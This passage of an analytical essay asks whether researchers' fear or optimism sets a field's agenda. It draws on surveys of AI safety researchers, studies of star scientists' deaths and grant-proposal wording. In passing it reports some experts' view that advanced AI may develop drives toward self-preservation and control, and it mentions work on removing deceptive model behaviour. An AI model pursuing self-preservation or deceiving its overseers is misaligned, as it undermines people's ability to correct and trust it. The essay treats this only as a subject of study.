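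Critics objected to the guest list. One guessed that the attendees represented perhaps 30 per cent of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. This critic thought the organisers had selected heavily for people close to one part of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Another critic listed five schools of thought outside that circle, including those of MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development and academic machine-learning researchers. An attendee thought about half of the five were decently represented.

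The guest list affects the comparison between early and late forecasts as well as the averages. Someone who expects AGI in 2080, or who puts the risk at one in a thousand, is unlikely to lead an AI safety organisation and so was unlikely to attend. The "later" group therefore consisted mostly of people who expected AGI within about 20 years and still considered it dangerous.

Many published forecasts have shortened since then. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their forecasts only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest in the group, gave only an even chance that AI better than a team of the best human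 AI researchers would arrive before 2029. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that such AI would probably arrive in 2027. They changed their minds mainly because METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly thanks to AI.

These milestones come earlier than AGI as the summit's organisers defined it, since that definition includes the work of barbers and builders. But if the attendees have revised their forecasts in the same direction, many who were in the "later" group in February would now be in the other group. If forecasts drive priorities, those people should also have become keener on work against misaligned AI. Asking the same 59 people again would show whether they have.

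### Tools, agents and a frightening story

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, mostly studied people outside the AI safety community. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part.

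Participants rated their agreement with nine statements about AI, and Field found that their answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to think future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch off an AI that misbehaved, and that the risk of catastrophe was overstated. They also wanted AGI sooner. People who saw AI as an "uncontrollable agent" expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

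Field's evidence that these are two distinct world views is a set of correlations between statements. The same correlations could appear if experts were spread along a single spectrum from unworried to worried, with most near the middle. Average agreement with each of the three "tool" statements was in fact close to the midpoint of the scale.

People who knew the safety literature were more likely to hold the "agent" view. Among those who knew about scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), only 15 per cent thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. The worry may also come first, since people who think AI is dangerous have more reason to read about the danger.

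Only 9.3 per cent of the participants were AI safety researchers, and most of these came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, which also funded the survey. The averages that Field reports for them are all multiples of one-seventh, so they probably describe just seven people. The safety researchers strongly disagreed that catastrophic risks were overstated, averaging 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, while people in industry averaged 3.57. The gap is large, but one would expect that, since the safety researchers had chosen to work on these risks.

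Field also ran an experiment in which each participant read one of four short texts, assigned at random, and then rated the nine statements again. The first text was by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the second came from Bill Joy's essay, which had worried nanotechnologists 25 years earlier. The third was a near-future scenario from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which Field chose because it was vivid and emotionally resonant. The fourth was a magazine article about preventing misuse of AI that mentioned neither AGI nor human extinction.

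The readings had very little effect. Concern about catastrophe rose slightly, but the rise could have been due to chance, and participants responded to the emotional scenario much as they did to the magazine article. They found Russell's text the most convincing.

Field takes the small changes as evidence that experts hold firm world views. They may, but the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 for each text. With groups of that size, a comparison of two sets of final ratings has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is about one point on the five-point scale. A few minutes' reading seems very unlikely to move an expert that far. Measuring how much each person's ratings changed would be more sensitive.

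Field did not measure participants' feelings, so we don't know whether the vivid text frightened them. One participant dismissed the assigned reading as "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", so dramatic writing may annoy some experts instead of alarming them. The texts also made different arguments about different technologies. Participants rated beliefs about AI, which may be harder to change than a choice between two projects they already like.

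### Neurotic researchers and optimistic leaders

Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, addressed the question more directly by measuring temperament and research preferences in the same people. They work at AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, and posted a questionnaire on LessWrong, an online forum that many AI safety researchers read. About 125 alignment researchers filled it in, most of them under 30. The survey is now dated, since most respondents did not expect AGI within five years.

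The researchers scored higher than the general population on neuroticism, the tendency to experience negative emotions, and the difference was larger than for any other trait on which they scored significantly higher. Berg and colleagues suggest that this tendency may help draw people to AI safety and may also put them off bold projects. However, they took their general population figures from an earlier study and did not match the two groups by age or sex. Younger adults tend to score higher on neuroticism and men lower, so it is unclear how much of the difference would remain after matching.

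AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, a longer version of the results, includes about 250 members of the effective altruism movement who did not work on alignment. They also scored higher than the general population on neuroticism, but they considered global health and animal welfare more promising causes than AI risk. This is another reason for caution, because a worried temperament may make people more likely to take up the world's problems without much affecting which problem they choose.

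The leaders of alignment organisations had unusually high trait optimism, even though their field is concerned with catastrophe. Berg and colleagues asked respondents whether they saw themselves as optimists or as having a "glass-half-full" mentality, and found "an interesting pocket of extremely optimistic alignment org leaders".

The finding is not very surprising, though. Few people would start an organisation to prevent a disaster unless they thought effort usually brings results, which is roughly Berg and colleagues' explanation. Alternatively, pessimists may found organisations too but give up sooner, or leaders may feel they ought to describe themselves as optimists. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations, and only about 22 people (18 per cent of the sample) said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation.

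One reader, who had started the questionnaire but not finished it, suspected that many of these leaders were junior people running small or informal groups. AE Studio replied that about 80 per cent of respondents had funding for their work and about 75 per cent had done it for more than a year. These figures support the sample of researchers more than the sample of leaders, because someone with a small grant and two volunteers can honestly claim to lead an organisation.

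Respondents to Berg and colleagues' survey found evaluations (tests of what AI models can and will do) and interpretability the most promising research. Practical methods for controlling models, such as removing deceptive behaviour, came next, followed by plans to have AI solve the safety problem. Theoretical work, such as designing provably safe systems, came last. Others in the field probably share these preferences, since a comment on AE Studio's longer version, written on behalf of the training programme MATS, reported similar ones among MATS applicants and mentors in summer 2024.

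Berg and colleagues suspect that researchers like evaluations and interpretability because they can make quick, measurable and prestigious progress in these areas. They call this a local optimum, meaning it looks best only when compared with similar options. They may be right, but they disclose that AE Studio wants to pursue neglected approaches, most of which they would class as theory, so they have an interest in concluding that the field has overlooked such work. They published the anonymised data, so others can check the results.

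In their most direct test of whether temperament predicts research preferences, Berg and colleagues used a computer program to predict respondents' positions on alignment questions from their personality, values and habits. Its predictions were better than chance. Self-control was the best single predictor of whether respondents saw promise in methods for controlling AI, and how much they valued liberty was the best single predictor of support for a pause in AI development. Neither trait is a measure of anxiety or optimism, and Berg and colleagues call the result interesting but "not particularly actionable".

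### How much do the correlations explain?

Berg and colleagues also found that people who discounted the future more tended to favour theory more. Psychologists measure discounting by offering people choices between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. In the usual formula, a reward A received after D days is worth A/(1 + kD) today, so a person with a k of 0.01 would value $100 in 100 days at $50 now. A higher k means less patience, and its correlation with support for theory was 0.19 (p = 0.03).

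Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for. The correlation here is 0.19, so discounting accounts for under 4 per cent of the variation in enthusiasm for theory (0.19 × 0.19 = 0.036).

The true correlation could also be moderate or almost zero, since the 95 per cent interval around 0.19 runs from about 0.015 to 0.35. To calculate this interval, statisticians convert the correlation r into z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for a sample of n people. With r = 0.19 and n = 125, z is 0.192 and its standard error is 0.091. They then go 1.96 standard errors in each direction from z and convert the results back into correlations.

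Even that interval understates the uncertainty if the researchers picked this correlation out of many because it looked interesting. The survey covered five personality traits, three moral values and at least five other characteristics, including risk-taking and optimism. Pairing these 13 measures with the four broad types of research gives 52 possible correlations. If none of them were real, one or two would still be expected to have a p-value of 0.03 or less by chance. Berg and colleagues describe the project as exploratory and say that others should try to replicate the main results.

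They explain the link by saying that people who discount the future feel less urgency about alignment, so they are happier with work that has no immediate use. The opposite result would have been just as easy to explain, because an impatient person might prefer an evaluation that takes a month to a theory that takes ten years. More than 70 per cent of respondents hardly discounted the future, so a few unusually impatient people may have produced much of the correlation.

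In the 2026 summit survey, people who expected AGI later tended to give lower estimates of existential risk. The correlation was −0.25, which accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation. With only 59 people, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.48 to 0.01, so the data are consistent with either no relationship or a fairly strong one. There is good reason to expect some relationship, since a later date gives people more time to prepare. But a correlation between two forecasts, however strong, would not show that frightened people choose different research.

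### Did anyone measure feelings?

Almost everything in the 2026 summit survey and Field's survey concerns beliefs about AI, including forecasts, or preferences about what people should do. The 2024 survey measured neuroticism, trait optimism and discounting, which are matters of temperament. None of the three surveys compared how frightened or hopeful people felt about AI with the research they favoured.

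A separate survey asked people working on AI safety about psychological difficulties. Fifty-four per cent reported anxiety or worry, and 29 per cent reported hopelessness or depression. These feelings were not necessarily about AI, because 60 per cent also reported imposter syndrome and many jobs in the field are short and insecure. Forty-five per cent had considered cutting back or leaving. If the most anxious people leave, the field's research agenda could shift, but the published figures do not include what kind of research the respondents did.

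The best clue about emotional tone is a 2024 survey in which Berg and colleagues asked alignment researchers for their own views and for their guesses about their community's views. Respondents were significantly more hopeful about making real progress on alignment before AGI than they thought their colleagues were. They also wrongly believed that most of their colleagues expected AGI within five years. So members thought their community was gloomier and more hurried than it was, perhaps because the people with the most alarming forecasts wrote the most about them.

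If researchers choose projects to fit what they think their colleagues believe, overestimating their colleagues' pessimism could change what they study. A student might avoid a ten-year theoretical project because they wrongly think most of their colleagues expect AGI within four years. But the same respondents were good at guessing which kinds of research their colleagues found promising, so they could have followed the community's research preferences even while misjudging its outlook.

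## How could one tell whether feeling, and not money or evidence, sets an agenda?

A historian who finds that a cheerful field ignored an important problem has to rule out several other explanations before blaming the cheerfulness. The field may have lacked money or methods for the problem. Its members may have had careers to protect, or people who cared about the problem may never have joined. The field may have had good evidence that other problems were more urgent. Or it may have become cheerful because its other work was going well. Each explanation would leave different evidence, and the hypothetical laboratory with the dying cultures is a small enough case to show the differences.

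### What one would see if feeling did nothing

Suppose the head of the laboratory ignores the contaminated cultures because no funder pays for work on contamination. A grant for that work should then change her plans within months, whatever the group's mood, and the work should stop when the grant ends. A gloomier laboratory with the same funders should ignore its contaminated cultures too. Research usually takes a year or more to turn into papers, so if the number of papers on a topic starts to grow before the money arrives, the growth must have another cause. If it starts to grow in the same month, researchers are probably relabelling existing work. A historian can check this by seeing whether they changed their methods and organisms as well as their papers' titles.

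Brunet and Müller argue that funders steer research agendas partly on an emotional level, because a big programme creates excitement as well as paying salaries. To separate the two effects, one would therefore study researchers who shared the excitement but didn't win a grant. If they moved into the field anyway and stayed there, money alone can't explain it, though some may have been hoping for a grant in the next round.

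If the cultures are neglected because nobody knows how to study them, both cheerful and gloomy laboratories should start studying them soon after someone invents the right tool. A lack of methods could explain why testing carbon nanotubes was delayed by a few years, but not why sex in bacteria went undiscovered for 38 years after the experiment became feasible.

If self-interest sets the agenda, people who share a mood but differ in job security should choose different problems. The student on a short contract would avoid the cultures, while the head, who has tenure, could risk trying them, even though both laugh at the same jokes. The student should also choose differently after getting a permanent job.

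If a group's priorities depend on who joins, each member's priorities should stay much the same from the day they arrive, and the group's should change only as people come and go. Two surveys of a field five years apart can't show this unless they follow the same people. Even if membership explains the group's priorities, feeling could still play a part, because cheerful people may have chosen a cheerful laboratory. Feeling had no effect only if people sorted themselves by something else, such as their training.

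If evidence of danger sets the agenda, calm outsiders given the same data should rank the problems much as the frightened founders do, and everyone should lose interest after reassuring tests. Recombinant DNA fits this pattern fairly well, since the strict rules lapsed after biologists tested for harm and found little sign of it. Watson is an exception, because he turned against strict rules before most of those tests were done.

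Finally, the mood may result from success or failure. If so, the founders' mood before the work began would predict nothing, and it would change only after results came in, as it did when MIRI's leaders lost hope in their 2017 research programme.

### Three famous fields

In recombinant DNA, nanotechnology and AI safety, the agenda seems to match the founders' tone, but each match has a serious rival explanation.

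| Field | Founders' tone | What the field prioritised | What it neglected | Strongest rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1971–1980 | Excited about the method; afraid of infection, then of politicians | Containment, weakened bacteria, tests of the danger | Biological weapons, rules for companies, ecology | The NIH could make rules only for research it funded |
| Nanotechnology, 1986–2008 | Hopeful about abundance; worried about grey goo, then about a public backlash | New materials, particles and devices | Molecular manufacturing and, at first, the toxicity of particles | Doubt that assemblers could work; few toxicologists in the field |
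| AI safety, 2000–2026 | Hopeful about AI at first, then increasingly grim | Alignment research and, at MIRI, a campaign to halt AI development | Possibly human takeover with the help of AI | New forecasts and disappointing results |

Every entry for tone includes both hope and fear, so almost any agenda would have matched one of them. For example, a historian can attribute nanotechnologists' low spending on toxicology to optimism, but could have attributed high spending to fear of a backlash.

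Studying only famous fields can also make emotion and neglect seem related when they aren't. Suppose there are 200 research fields, half of them have openly emotional founders, and half of each group neglect an important problem. Emotion and neglect are then unrelated, with 50 fields in each of the four combinations. But writers like a good story, so they mostly choose emotional founders who missed something important, and rarely write about calm ones who covered their subject adequately. Someone who read only the histories of those emotional founders would find strong feeling and neglect together in all 50 fields.

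The three cases are also not independent. Yudkowsky's institute was in a hurry to build AI partly because he feared the nanotechnology that Drexler had described, so worry in one field directly influenced another. Even if the cases were independent, with only three fields, tone and neglect would have to correlate at more than 0.997 to reach the usual standard of statistical significance.

Single cases can help show how feeling might affect the choice of problems. Berg's decision to postpone his virus experiment is good evidence that worry sometimes affects this choice, but it doesn't show how often.

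### Do founders matter at all?

A field might take the same course whoever founded it, in which case its founders' moods can't matter much. *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (Frickel and Gross, 2005), for example, uses social conditions to explain when new movements emerge, gain prestige and become stable.

The deaths of leading scientists offer a way to check, because they usually have nothing to do with the state of the subject. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, started with 12,935 elite life scientists and identified 452 who had died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61. For each paper that one of these 452 had led in the last five years of life, an algorithm found other papers with similar titles, abstracts and subject keywords. Azoulay and colleagues treated each cluster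 as a subfield and compared the resulting 3,076 subfields with 31,142 others, built in the same way around similar papers by elite scientists who were still alive.

After a star scientist died, their former co-authors published 20.7 per cent fewer papers in the subfield, relative to the comparison group. Scientists who had never worked with the star published 8.6 per cent more, and after five years their gain offset the co-authors' loss. NIH grants followed much the same pattern. Most of the growth came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before. It was concentrated in influential papers, with a rise of about 38 per cent in those that ended up in the top 1 per cent by citations. The scientists behind this growth did not publish more overall, so the deaths must have led them to switch from other work.

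The stars don't seem to have kept outsiders away by controlling money or journals. In their last five years, only three of the 452 sat on NIH review panels and only three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leading figure. Papers by non-collaborators rose by about 13 per cent after the death of a star who had been cited more than the median. For less-cited stars the rise was about 4 per cent, which could easily be chance. Surviving co-authors may also have put newcomers off, since growth was weaker where they had received a large part of the subfield's NIH money. Azoulay and colleagues point out that these comparisons between types of subfield are only correlations.

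This is strong evidence that leading scientists influence who works on what, but it is not evidence about mood, because nobody recorded whether the 452 stars were cheerful or gloomy. The reluctant outsiders may have feared a powerful critic or calmly judged that their work would get little attention next to the star's. A star's death also removes their ideas and skills along with their temperament.

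The newcomers mostly worked on the subfield's mainstream questions, using newer ideas from elsewhere. So the stars may have affected who studied a problem, and how, more than which problems people considered central. But the method makes this result likely, because the algorithm would probably have left out a paper on a question nobody in the subfield had asked. The stars were eminent in their subfields but had not necessarily founded them. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to subjects with a different structure, such as pure mathematics, where people work in tiny groups, or particle physics, where they share enormous machines.

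### Fun on remote islands

The sociologist John Parker spent fifteen years doing fieldwork on the Resilience Alliance, a small group of scientists who pioneered the study of people and ecosystems as a single system. In *Island Time* (2025), he examines the part that faith, solidarity, fun and "flow" (complete absorption in a task) played in the group's new theories, and how places such as remote islands can help people to be creative. In an earlier article, Parker and Edward Hackett argued that short, intense meetings in isolated places gave the group's members the energy to develop ideas and to withstand outsiders who doubted them. They also thought that this closeness made scepticism harder to manage.

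In *Emotions in Scientific Work and Scientific Creativity*, a talk that reviewed eight decades of research, Parker went further and called collective emotion essential for scientific collaboration and large scientific movements. That is a strong claim for this kind of evidence. To justify it, a sociologist would also need to study groups that had the islands, the faith and the fun but never started a field, and few people would spend fifteen years studying such a group.

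Parker and Hackett's evidence also bears more on whether a founding group stays together than on which problems it picks. Solidarity from good times on an island could keep a group of ecologists working on resilience for years, but it could also have kept them working on something else.

### Measuring tone from text

Nobody can follow 200 founding groups for fifteen years each, so a broader test would have to estimate tone from documents. The best-developed method comes from research on grant proposals. Neil Millar and colleagues read funded NIH applications and compiled a list of 139 words that applicants use to promote their work, such as "revolutionary" and "unique". In *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science*, Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024) counted these words in the full text of successful and unsuccessful proposals, 13,520 of them to the Novo Nordisk Foundation,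 a large private funder in Denmark, and 3,210 to the NIH and the US National Science Foundation (NSF). About one word in a hundred was on the list.

Peng and colleagues estimated that proposals to a Danish foundation had an 11 per cent chance of being funded if their wording was the least promotional and a 21 per cent chance if it was the most promotional, after adjusting for the applicant's publications, citations, age, gender and earlier grants.

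Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success*, analysed 11,535 medical applications and found that each extra percentage point of promotional words went with roughly 50 per cent higher odds of funding. But proposals typically differed by only about 0.4 of a point. With the foundation's average success rate of 17.4 per cent as the starting point, a difference of that size would raise an applicant's chance to just under 20 per cent. Without adjustment, promotional words made up 1.02 per cent of the foundation's funded proposals and 0.98 per cent of its unfunded ones, a difference of about one word per proposal.

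Promotional language may not have caused the proposals' success. Peng and colleagues found that proposals with such language also combined earlier research in more unusual ways, so some of the enthusiasm was probably deserved.

Promotional words are also a poor guide to how the applicant felt. Qiu and colleagues found that these words made up 1.2 per cent of the text among the youngest applicants and 0.8 per cent among the oldest, and that people who asked for more money used more of them. Young researchers are the least likely to have secure jobs, so an anxious postdoc may well write the most enthusiastic-sounding proposal. Counting promotional words measures the tone that applicants think they should show, so it is better evidence of feeling rules than of what applicants feel.

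Peng and colleagues used software to rate how positive each sentence was, and general positivity did not predict funding once they controlled for promotional words. Reviewers may therefore have been responding to the promotional language, or to the ideas it promoted, rather than to a positive tone.

Counting words from a list is an imperfect measure even of salesmanship. In *Hype or not?*, Batalo, Shimomoto and Millar (2025) examined 50 uses of each of 11 words about novelty in NIH abstracts. "Innovative" was promotional in 82 per cent of cases, but "novel" in only 36 per cent and "first" in 34 per cent. "First" often referred to something like the first weeks of a treatment. The three judges initially disagreed about 119 of the 550 sentences. The full list also includes "senior", "international" and "scientific".

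The list of 139 promotional words also includes "alarming", "dire" and "devastating", because an applicant can promote a project by making the problem sound terrible. A program that measured enthusiasm by counting all 139 words would therefore score a frightening description of a disease as enthusiastic.

Counting fear is even harder, because many fields study hazards. A toxicologist who writes "toxic" forty times is naming what they study. In machine learning, "catastrophic forgetting" is the technical term for a network losing old skills as it learns new ones. A program that counted such terms as fear would label most safety researchers as fearful, and the counting method itself would then produce a link between fear and safety research.

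It would be safer to leave out the subject's vocabulary and look for statements about the writer's own feelings, such as "I was alarmed". People could check a sample without knowing what the field went on to study, though they won't always agree. When Peng and colleagues asked three people to label sentences from grant abstracts as positive, neutral or negative, each pair agreed on only 66 to 76 per cent of the sentences.

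The amount of promotional language customary in research writing also changes over time. In funded NIH proposals, promotional words rose from about 6,000 per million words in 1985 to 13,000 in 2020. A founder writing in 2020 would therefore look about twice as enthusiastic as one writing in 1985, unless researchers compared each with other writers of the same period.

In texts written since late 2022, the tone may come from a chatbot rather than the author. Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants* (2026) reports that proposals with stronger signs of AI writing were four percentage points more likely to win NIH funding and were closer to work the agency had already funded. It found no such link with NSF funding. Deleting the promotional words would not remove the chatbot's influence. When the researchers deleted them in *The Rise of Large Language Models*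 (2026), their estimates of how much AI had contributed to each abstract hardly changed. A study of founders' moods should probably exclude texts written after 2022.

### A test across many fields

A fair test would start by selecting fields without regard to how dramatic their histories were, for example by listing every subject that got its own journal between 1970 and 2005. The list should include fields that later died out.

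For each field, readers would code what the founders wrote before the agenda formed, for example before the first grant programme or the first twenty papers. They would record feelings and forecasts separately. Letters and diaries would be better sources than proposals, because the founders had less reason to promote their work in them.

Specialists from neighbouring fields would then list the problems that informed people considered important at the time, using only documents from that period to avoid hindsight. Other researchers would count the papers on each problem over the next fifteen years. A field's neglect score could be the share of listed problems that received less than 1 per cent of the field's papers.

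The researchers would need to commit to a prediction before they saw the counts, because otherwise they could explain any result afterwards, as with the three famous fields. They might predict that fields with anxious founders neglect useful applications and those with hopeful founders neglect hazards. They would also need to compare fields with similar budgets, tools and career prospects.

Even then, an unmeasured difference between fields could produce the correlation, so it would help to find events that changed a field's mood but not its money or evidence. Such events are rare. A laboratory accident frightens people but is also evidence about the danger. The political attack on NIH grants for sex research in 2003 also gave researchers good reason to expect less money later. A frightening film might give researchers no new evidence, but it could also frighten the politicians who fund them.

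The sudden death of a founder might be a better test. Researchers could compare fields that lost an unusually gloomy founder with fields that lost an equally eminent but cheerful one. Both groups would lose ideas, skills and grants, so those effects should roughly cancel out. If the founders' moods had mattered, the two groups' agendas should move in different directions. Azoulay and colleagues studied 452 deaths, of which 185 were sudden, so the life sciences may have enough cases for a rough comparison.

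Testing the main correlation, between founders' tone and later neglect, would require many more fields than historians have compared so far. Suppose the true correlation is 0.2, about the size of the link between impatience and support for theory among alignment researchers. Converting it to Fisher's z, as for that link, gives 0.203, with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3) for n fields. For 80 per cent of studies to find a significant result, the true value has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero. So n = (2.80/0.203)² + 3, or about 194 fields.

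That assumes perfect measurement. Errors in measuring tone and neglect would shrink the observed correlation. If 60 per cent of the variation in tone scores and 70 per cent of the variation in neglect scores reflected real differences between fields, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as about 0.13, and the study would need about 465 fields. Fields that share founders would also add less information than unrelated fields. Azoulay and colleagues allowed for a similar problem by treating all of one star scientist's subfields as related.

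Sorting papers into subfields is easy, since an algorithm produced more than 34,000 subfields for the study of deaths. Finding the founders' early letters and compiling the lists of important problems would take much longer. At three weeks per field, one historian would need about twelve years to cover 194 fields, and a team of six would need two.
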